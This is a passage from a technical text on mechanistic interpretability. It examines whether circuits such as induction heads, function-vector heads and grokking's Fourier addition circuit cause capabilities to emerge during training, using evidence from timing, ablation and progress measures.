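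A researcher can also create a coincidence by using the outcome to choose the window. To continue the invented example, if someone finds the interval in which a capability jumped and then checks 20 unrelated internal measures, each of which jumps once at random, the chance that at least one jumps in that interval is 1 − (14/15)^20, or about 75 per cent. Olsson and colleagues chose their window by the token-loss difference, but they had less freedom to search, because earlier work had already described induction heads and given a reason to look for them. The safest course is to fix the rule for dating each change in advance and apply it to the circuit and the capability separately. Hoogland and colleagues did something close to this when they drew their stage boundaries without reference to heads or tasks. It also helps to choose and test on different data. Dahiya and Blondin picked the checkpoint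 with the lowest accuracy using one set of names and confirmed it with another.

Sometimes the two scores measure the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that causes and effects have to be distinct events. For example, typing "L-e-w" does not cause someone to type "Lewis", because it is part of typing "Lewis". Researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random strings, so if the capability score were accuracy at continuing such strings, the two curves would rise together almost by definition. The token-loss difference overlaps less with the circuit score because it is measured on ordinary text, but ordinary text also contains repetition, and there is evidence that the measure mostly tracks copying. Researchers can reduce the overlap by measuring the circuit from the weights and the capability on problems whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

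The choice of metric can also make a steady improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the full answer right 0.1 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per token the figure is 2.8 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 35 per cent. As accuracy per token rises steadily, accuracy on full answers stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. They reported that over 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match, as in this example,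 or a metric that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some breaks remain on continuous scores. On certain tasks, models stayed near chance until their training loss fell below a particular level, and only then improved. Researchers can check whether a break comes from the scoring by plotting a continuous score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, beside the accuracy. The token-loss difference passes this check because it is already continuous. The circuit's score should be checked too, because counting the heads that exceed a threshold, as Xu did, can make a gradual strengthening look abrupt.

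Averages can conceal changes in individual abilities. If a hundred abilities each improve suddenly but at different times, their average may improve smoothly. An ability can even get worse while the average improves. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. Accuracy on their task reached its lowest point in the middle of this decline. Researchers have to break the average down by task or by token to find such changes.

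### Circuits that change under a smooth accuracy curve

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a problem that copying cannot solve. Each prompt shows four items with their labels and then a fifth item, which is never one of the four, for the model to label. The labels follow one of three tasks, which label the same items differently, so the model has to infer from the examples which task applies. The network has two layers of attention followed by a small MLP that picks the label.

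With one head per layer, accuracy rises in three jumps, to about 30 to 40 per cent, then 75, then 100. Minegishi and colleagues found a different circuit at each level. In the first, both layers attend only to the fifth item, so the model can narrow the answer to that item's three possible labels but has to guess among them. In the second, the first layer begins to attend to the labels in the examples but does not match them to their items. In the third, the first layer joins each item to its label and the second layer uses the pairs. The measures of these attention patterns shift at the boundaries between the phases. However, Minegishi and colleagues placed those boundaries wherever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps, so the timing alone is open to the same doubt as any window chosen from the outcome.

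They had better evidence for the middle circuit. In a simplified version with two tasks, each item has two possible labels, and no item or label appears twice in a prompt. If one of the two candidates is already in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other candidate. With K kinds of item and as many labels, this happens with probability

1 − C(K−2, 4) / C(K−1, 4) = 4/(K−1),

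where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Otherwise the model guesses and is right half the time. With nine kinds of item, for example, the probability is one half and accuracy should reach 75 per cent. Minegishi and colleagues trained models with different values of K, using a mask to isolate this circuit, and the accuracies closely matched the theory. An observation like this can break the tie in the worked example. If the circuit produces the improvement, its workings fix how large the improvement should be. An unspecified shared cause gives no reason to expect that particular number.

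When the network had several heads in each layer, circuit formation no longer coincided with a clear jump in accuracy. Different heads moved towards different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly, although the measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly. A researcher who looked for circuits only where accuracy jumped would have missed them. A smooth capability curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the network. The best-known coincidences may also be unrepresentative, because researchers notice a circuit's timing most easily when the circuit is large enough, and separate enough from other circuits, to visibly change the curve.

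### A model that has the information and prefers the wrong name

Indirect object identification tests whether a language model can tell who receives something. After the words "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers usually count an answer as correct if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than the repeated name, "John", so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) describes 15 training runs, from two model families, in which accuracy falls below 50 per cent and then recovers.

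The experiments used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In the 160-million-weight Pythia model, a probe at the second "John" could tell that the name was a repeat 99 per cent of the time, at a point in training when the model's accuracy on the task was 41 per cent. The information that the model needed was present, but the model was not yet using it to choose the right name. A probe scored roughly 89 per cent on the same network before any training, so training had raised the probe's accuracy by only about 10 percentage points. Dating the circuit by when this information became readable would therefore place most of it at step 0.

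Dahiya and Blondin tested whether this readable signal caused the wrong answers. They took the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, 31.7 per cent on their prompts, found the direction in the model's internal vectors that separated repeated names from new ones, and subtracted it. Accuracy fell to 29 per cent rather than recovering, and to 23 per cent when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference.

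Dahiya and Blondin traced the error instead to a set of 21 attention heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference moved towards the right name. When they changed only the information that the heads read at the first "John", the heads promoted whichever name had been substituted. The low point falls at about 4 billion tokens, inside the window in which induction heads form, but this timing is no reason to identify the copying heads as induction heads. Dahiya and Blondin do not do so, and at the final "to" in the example, strict induction would look back to "went to the" and promote "the", not "John".

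The recovery coincides with the growth of another head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name. This head gave under 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85 per cent at step 3,000, the next checkpoint, when accuracy was recovering. Judged by timing alone, the two match closely. Dahiya and Blondin also put the head's weights from the end of training into the model at step 2,000, leaving everything else unchanged, and accuracy rose from 32 to 69 per cent. Doing the same in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights raised accuracy to 89 and 81 per cent.

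The trained head is therefore enough to reverse most of the wrong answers. This is stronger evidence for the formation claim than the shared date, but it doesn't establish the claim. The transplanted weights had been through 141,000 more steps of training than the model that received them, and at step 3,000 the head lowered the repeated name much less than at the end. Other heads also contribute, since disabling this one in the finished 160-million-weight model still leaves accuracy at 78 per cent. The experiments also don't explain why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or that the order may come from the training data. They write that testing this would require changing the data or intervening on the copying during training, and seeing how the suppression changes.

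## What ablating a finished model adds

A circuit can form at the same time as a capability without the network using it for that capability. Ablating the circuit in the trained network tests whether the network uses it. Researchers can remove a component's output in several ways, and these can give different results for the same attention head.

### Three ways to remove a head

An attention head adds a vector to the running total at each position. In zero ablation, the researcher replaces that vector with zeros and runs the rest of the network as usual. The text, the weights and all earlier computations stay fixed. Later heads receive a changed total, so their queries, keys and values can change, and they may attend to different positions.

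Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average over a reference set of texts. Suppose one entry of a head's output vector is 5 at repeated names, which make up a tenth of the tokens, and 3 everywhere else, so its average is 3.2. Zero ablation removes the full 5 at a repeated name, including the 3 that later layers receive at every token and may depend on. Mean ablation sets the entry to 3.2 at every token, so later layers get roughly their usual input, but the head's output no longer distinguishes repeated names from other tokens.

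Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used for their main results, takes two runs. In the first, the researchers record every head's attention pattern in the intact network. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and force all the other heads to use their recorded patterns. Removing the head can then change what later heads copy, but not which positions they copy from.

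This matters for the induction circuit because the previous-token head's role is to help the induction head find the right position. Zero-ablating the previous-token head disables the induction head as well. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the recorded pattern keeps the induction head attending to "Dursley", so the previous-token head can look unimportant. This method measures what a head contributes through its own output, but not its effect on where other heads attend.

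### Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from their small models at checkpoints throughout training and measuring the loss each time. They present these ablations as Argument 3 and call them "by far our strongest evidence" for the models tested.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads appear to account for almost all of the in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference, from the start of the window in which the heads form until the end of training. The researchers rate the evidence as strong and causal, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some of the in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it.

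The result is easy to interpret in these models because they have no MLPs. Apart from some rescaling, the scores they give possible next tokens are a sum of terms from the attention heads plus one term that depends only on the current token. That last term cannot use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. With the attention patterns frozen, removing a head subtracts every term that involves it.

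The researchers also compared the effects of ablation with the change during training. For each of 10,000 tokens, they recorded how much the loss changed between the start and end of the window, and how much it changed when they removed a given head. Removing an induction head tended to reverse the change from the window, so tokens that had become easier to predict became harder again. This would not have happened if another mechanism had produced most of the improvement and induction heads had merely formed alongside it.

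Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, as if the damage had improved in-context learning. The researchers explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If removing a head weakens its general knowledge, the context can help more, so the difference grows even though the model as a whole is worse. They could not explain why removing one non-induction head in the six-layer attention-only model also seemed to reverse the changes in the window. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

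"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence from small models with MLPs as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that they account for most of it. An MLP combines the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing several heads may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. Removing a head might push an MLP's inputs outside the range in which it works properly, which would make the head look important even if it carried no useful information. Or an MLP might use two heads but work well enough with either one, in which case removing just one would understate its importance.

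Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, because it would have taken too much compute. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each run takes longer, so they estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as the number of weights to the power 1.33. A model with 13 billion weights would need about 10,000 times as much as one with 13 million. For large models, their argument that induction heads perform most in-context learning rested mainly on timing.

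### Few-shot accuracy depends on different heads

Yin and Steinhardt ablated larger models and used both measures of in-context learning. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which they identified by a causal test.

The test starts from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The researchers average a head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and put the averaged output in place of the head's own. The head's function-vector score is

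P(right answer | shuffled prompt, averaged output) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt).

A high score means that the head's average output carries enough information about the task to make up for some of what the shuffling destroyed.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads and function-vector heads as the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove heads that carry task information.

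To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers used "ablation with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place, and vice versa. They mean-ablated 1 to 20 per cent of each model's heads and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others.

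Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy most, removing induction heads lowered it less, and removing random heads lowered it least. With exclusion, in models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two types had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size. Replacing a head's output with zeros, or with the output of another random head, led to the same conclusion.

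By contrast, removing either type of head from the smallest models affected the token-loss difference little more than removing random heads did. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank as the models got larger. So even within one finished model, the claim that induction heads carry out in-context learning can be true on one measure and mostly false on the other.

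The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. But it does not explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads. More importantly, exclusion sets aside the heads that score highly on both measures, so this design would not detect whether those heads help with few-shot tasks partly by doing induction.

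### When timing and ablation point to different heads

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appear near step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rise sharply, then level off or fall slightly. Function-vector heads appear near step 16,000, and their scores rise gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy begins to rise at about the time induction heads appear and keeps rising throughout training.

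The timing alone suggests that induction heads are responsible for few-shot learning, whereas the ablations alone suggest function-vector heads. The two findings are compatible, because the ablations were done at the end of training and the coincidence occurred near the start. Induction heads might have produced the early rise in accuracy, with function-vector heads taking over later. The rise began long before function-vector heads appeared, so they probably did not start it, unless they had some effect while their scores were still too low to stand out. Removing induction heads from the model at, say, step 8,000 would show whether the early accuracy depended on them.

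The histories of individual heads suggest a closer connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction, and they offer two conjectures to explain the pattern.

The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A head would learn the simpler mechanism first, which helps it learn the more complex one, and then drop the simpler mechanism once the other works better. This fits the one-way change and the finding that the remaining pure induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy. It does not explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

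The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, they still do induction, but their induction scores fall because they now split their attention between several functions. This would explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated. But if function-vector heads needed induction, removing those with low induction scores should have less effect, and it still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy.

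Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture but present both as speculation. A head that changes from one function to another need not have benefited from the first function. It might be in a good position for both, for example because it comes after layers that supply information both functions need.

### Ablations that seem to show the opposite

A year earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested. Using mean ablation, they removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B). For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

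The main tasks involved abstract patterns. In the repetition task, for example, the model sees strings of letters labelled "Foo" if they repeat, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random, and then labels a new string. In another task, the model labels pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The examples never included the same words as the new pair, so the model could not succeed by finding an exact match. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

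| Task | Intact model | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% of heads at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% of heads at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs by category | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

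On ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads brought accuracy with examples close to what the models achieved without any examples.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results differ from earlier work: earlier researchers often used the token-loss difference, some studied only small models, and none separated induction heads from function-vector heads. Only the third applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in large models. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without excluding those that were also function-vector heads, they also found that this did more harm than removing random heads. They suggest that much of this harm came from heads that also carried task information.

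However, this explanation does not easily account for another of Crosbie and Shutova's results. In an experiment called attention knockout, they stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This blocks the attention that induction requires and leaves the rest of the head working. On the repetition task, blocking it in the top 1 per cent of heads lowered accuracy by 26 points, compared with 32 for removing the heads. If the damage had come entirely from some other function of these heads, blocking the induction pattern should have lowered accuracy much less.

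Knockout does not settle the question either. It stops a head from attending to tokens that followed something similar to the current one, and in these prompts those tokens are often the labels of earlier examples. A function-vector head might also need to attend to those labels to identify the task, so blocking them could disable both induction and the function-vector mechanism. On word pairs, where exact matching doesn't help, blocking the pattern in the top 3 per cent of heads lowered performance by 17 points, and removing the heads lowered it by 30. The heads therefore seem to do something besides induction on word pairs.

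The tasks also differ. In the pattern tasks, the right label is always in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply it directly, but when the task is to give the opposite of a new word, the answer usually is not in the prompt. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which tasks count as in-context learning. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with exclusion would show how much of the difference comes from the heads and how much from the tasks.

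How much a model relies on induction heads can also depend on how its developers trained it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was a standard 36-layer transformer with 3 billion weights. The second started shallow and grew to 36 layers as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers. The third was a "looped" model that applied one block of eight layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads at the end of training descended from heads that already did induction early on. An implementation claim that holds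 for one model may therefore fail for another of similar size.

### Redundancy

A head can contribute more to a model's performance than the damage from removing it suggests, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. In each prompt, the network sees two labelled images and has to label a third that matches one of them. The labels change at random between prompts, so the network has to use the prompt and cannot rely on memorised labels.

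The trained network is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Its second layer has eight heads, many of which became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowers accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head has almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads except Head 3, accuracy was still about 98 per cent. Removing Head 3 alone doesn't reveal how much it can do, because the other seven heads together do the task about as well as Head 3 does by itself.

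A simplified calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the gap between the model's score for the right label and its score for the wrong one. With both heads, the gap is 8, and the probability of the right label is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97 per cent. With one head, the gap is 4 and the probability is 98.2 per cent. With neither, it is 50 per cent. The heads contribute equally to the gap, but removing one lowers the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while then removing the other lowers it by about 48.

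Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on experiments that remove one part at a time. Keeping one head and removing the rest was more informative, because each head's performance alone closely matched how strongly it attended to the right label. They also found redundancy in the first layer, where three previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads. Each of the three could by itself bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

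Large models show the same pattern. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B barely affected its ability to recognise patterns like those in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, but removing more than three effectively disabled that ability. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which tested recall of lists in order, removing one induction head again made little difference, and the effect became clear only when about ten or more were removed. With 50 induction heads removed, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B moved on to the next list item with a probability of 0.28, compared with 0.90 with 50 random heads removed.

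### Damage that misleads

A large effect can be misleading too. Replacing a head's output with zeros may give later layers an input they never receive in ordinary use, and they may respond badly to it. Accuracy can then fall even if the head carried no information that the task needed. Mean ablation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the average of many outputs may be unlike any one of them.

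The result of a mean ablation also depends on the texts averaged. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary English sentences, and Yin and Steinhardt averaged over prompts from their tasks. Averaging over task prompts preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the question-and-answer format, which averaging over ordinary sentences largely removes. Removing random heads shows how much harm comes from disruption in general, and this comparison is most informative when the random heads come from the same layers as the heads being studied.

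Even when the damage is specific, it shows only that the network needs something in the head's output. A head may do several jobs, and its label describes one of them. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", describes a way to check how much of a head's effect its label explains. In two-layer models, Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention pattern with the one a simple rule would produce. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple version of the induction rule recovered about 65 per cent, and a version that also matched pairs of tokens recovered 10 per cent more. Neither version captures the remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution.

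A group of heads can also include heads with opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers", which promote the answer that the examples call for, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the whole group shows only the net effect, which can be smaller than the effect of removing the writers alone.

A large effect from removing a head also doesn't make that head special. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and tested how well they continued a repeated sequence. In three of the models, this did clearly more damage than removing random heads, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by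 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

Saldaña Ulloa also used ablation to test whether induction heads contribute to another ability that develops in the same training run. As it trains, the 160-million-weight Pythia model becomes better at telling real words from strings of letters that English does not allow. Removing the strongest induction head left the gap between real words and illegal strings almost unchanged, at 4.36 bits per byte compared with 4.32 before. Other induction heads may still contribute, since they can be redundant, but removing this one clearly affected copying but not spelling, as one would expect if it were specific to copying.

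### Removing a head is different from never having had it

Even if researchers solved all these problems and showed that a finished model cannot do a task without its induction heads, they would still not know whether the model needed those heads to learn the task. Ablation removes a part from a network that developed with that part in place. Later layers learned to use the induction heads' output, and training put little pressure on other heads to do the same job because the error was already gone. The ablated network gets no further training to adjust to the loss. If the induction heads had never formed, the error would have remained, and training might have reduced it in another way.

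Conversely, a part that a finished model can do without may have been important earlier in training. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output lowers the final accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. At earlier checkpoints, the same contribution helped reduce the loss, which examining only the finished network would not reveal.

Barez and colleagues recommend retesting an explanation at neighbouring checkpoints and in runs with different random seeds, because the parts of a model that carry out a capability can change during training. To find out what a model needed to learn a capability, they turn to experiments that intervene during training. In one of these, Chen and colleagues suppressed an attention pattern, which delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it.

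Ablating a finished model can show that it depends on a circuit, but not that forming the circuit caused a capability to improve during training. Finding that the circuit formed just as the capability improved does not establish this either, because the timing and ablation results may concern different heads, as they do for few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models, or different mechanisms in the same head. Even when they concern the same head doing the same thing, the capability might have begun with a simpler mechanism that the circuit later replaced.

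Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint closes most of that gap, which is why Olsson and colleagues' results for small attention-only models are much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing. The token-loss difference depended on induction heads as soon as it began to rise, so it is very unlikely that a separate mechanism produced the rise while induction heads merely formed at the same time. Together, the timing and the ablations show that induction heads were carrying out the new ability when it appeared, which neither could show alone.

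Ablations of a finished model still leave open what would have happened during training without those heads. Another mechanism might have produced the same improvement at nearly the same point, in which case the formation claim would be false even though the heads produced the improvement in the actual run. The prerequisite claim remains open for the same reason. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge this about their conjecture that induction heads give rise to function-vector heads. They propose testing it by removing induction heads during training and seeing how function-vector heads develop.

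## Tracking a known circuit through grokking

Olsson and colleagues could repeat their ablations at every checkpoint of a small model, but they knew only part of what an induction head does in ordinary text. For small networks that learn modular addition, researchers have worked out nearly the whole algorithm, so they can measure how well the network would perform at each checkpoint using only that algorithm or with it removed. They found that most of the circuit develops before test accuracy jumps.

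### Progress that the loss does not show

The idea of measuring hidden progress comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a problem called sparse parity. Each input is a string of bits, only a few of which matter. The label depends on whether the number of 1s among those few is odd or even, and the network has to discover which bits they are. If three of 40 bits matter, there are 9,880 possible sets. Even someone who has found two of the three bits still has to guess the label, because the third flips it half the time.

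During training, the loss stays at the level of guessing for a long time and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the training updates slightly favour the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this advantage until it affects the output. They therefore rejected the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits, though one would expect the same loss curve from such a search. They introduced the term "progress measure" for a quantity that tracks this gradual improvement while the loss is still flat. One of their measures was how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

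Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for quantities that change before the grokking jump, vary more smoothly than it does and have a causal link to it. They built these measures from a circuit, first working out what a trained network computes and then going back through its training to see when that computation began.

### The network and its task

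The task is addition modulo 113, on the numbers 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

The researchers trained the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers (30 per cent) and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the training data.

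Nanda and colleagues trained the model five times from different random seeds, for 40,000 epochs each. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### How the circuit adds 50 and 80

The circuit's addition can be pictured on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0. At what Nanda and colleagues call frequency 14, each number is 14 marks further round the dial than the one before, so 50 is at mark 22 and 80 is at mark 103. Adding 22 and 103 gives 125, which wraps around to mark 12. The right answer to 50 + 80 is 130 − 113 = 17, which is also at mark 12. The circuit needs no separate step for wrapping around, because a full turn leads back to the same mark.

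The network represents a position on the dial by its cosine and sine. At frequency k, the inputs a and b sit at the angles α = w_k a and β = w_k b, where w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

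For each possible answer c, which sits at the angle γ = w_k c, the output weights turn these into

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ,

and add up the results for several frequencies. The right answer gets the maximum value of 1 at every frequency.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 9 sits at mark 13, next to the correct answer 17, and scores 0.9985. At frequency 35, 17 is at mark 30 and 9 is at mark 89, almost on the opposite side of the dial, so 9 scores about −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 9 would score about 1.4.

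### Evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the network works this way. They began with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention patterns, the neurons' activity and the output scores also rose and fell regularly as the input numbers changed, which would be unlikely by chance.

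The output weights gave more specific evidence. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the weights between the neurons and the answers with an error under 0.55 per cent. The neurons' activity along each direction closely matched the cosine or sine of α + β that the algorithm requires.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in that neuron's activity.

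Finally, they used ablation. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores clearly raised the loss. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. But when they kept the key frequencies and removed everything else from the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

This last result is the strongest support for the implementation claim, because keeping only the circuit would have made the answers worse if the circuit had left out something the finished network needed. The other four networks gave the same results, with three or four key frequencies each, although the frequencies differed between networks.

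### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures to follow the circuit through training. At each checkpoint, they computed the network's scores for every pair of inputs and split those scores into waves.

Restricted loss is the loss after setting everything to zero except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it used only the Fourier circuit.

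Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. The network can get these pairs right either by memorising the answers or by calculating them. Memorised answers should involve many frequencies, so losing a few should do little damage, whereas a network that calculates its answers should fail without the key frequencies. A rise in excluded loss during training therefore means that the network is coming to rely on the circuit for pairs it had previously memorised.

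The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely move, but the network is changing how it fits the training pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase and more steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives both phases. The circuit can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours the circuit and eventually removes the memorised answers. In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss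 did not rise, which suggests the circuit never formed.

### Why test performance lags behind the circuit

The delay might come partly from the choice of metric, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued about other sudden abilities. In an example from the deep learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but its accuracy could still be zero if a wrong answer stayed slightly more probable on each question.

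That cannot be the whole explanation. The change from 0.01 to 0.45 would cut the loss from 4.6 to 0.8, but the test loss of Nanda and colleagues' network stayed flat throughout circuit formation.

Interference from the memorised answers is a better explanation. On a pair the network has never seen, the circuit raises the score of the right answer, but the parts that memorised the training pairs also raise other scores more or less arbitrarily. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing those parts and keeping only the key frequencies. During training, the network did better this way than it did intact, so it had in effect learned to add while the memorised answers were still interfering with its output.

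### What this means for arguments from timing

Restricted and excluded loss are better evidence than a match between two curves because each point comes from an intervention on the network. A high excluded loss on the training pairs means that the network depends on the key frequencies to get those pairs right at that checkpoint, whereas a high prefix-matching score means only that a head attends to certain positions. The two losses therefore test the implementation claim repeatedly as the circuit develops.

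They also show that looking for an exact coincidence would have been misleading. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, but the circuit had been forming since about epoch 1,400. Someone searching for a circuit that appeared at the jump would have dated this circuit thousands of epochs too late, or ruled it out because it appeared too early.

A different measurement of the same circuit would have made its formation appear to coincide with the rise in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also computed the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths in the weights. It is high when a few frequencies account for most of the total. The coefficient rises slowly at first and then sharply during cleanup, at the same time as test accuracy. But it rises when other frequencies disappear as well as when the key ones grow, so its sharp rise is a poor guide to when the circuit formed.

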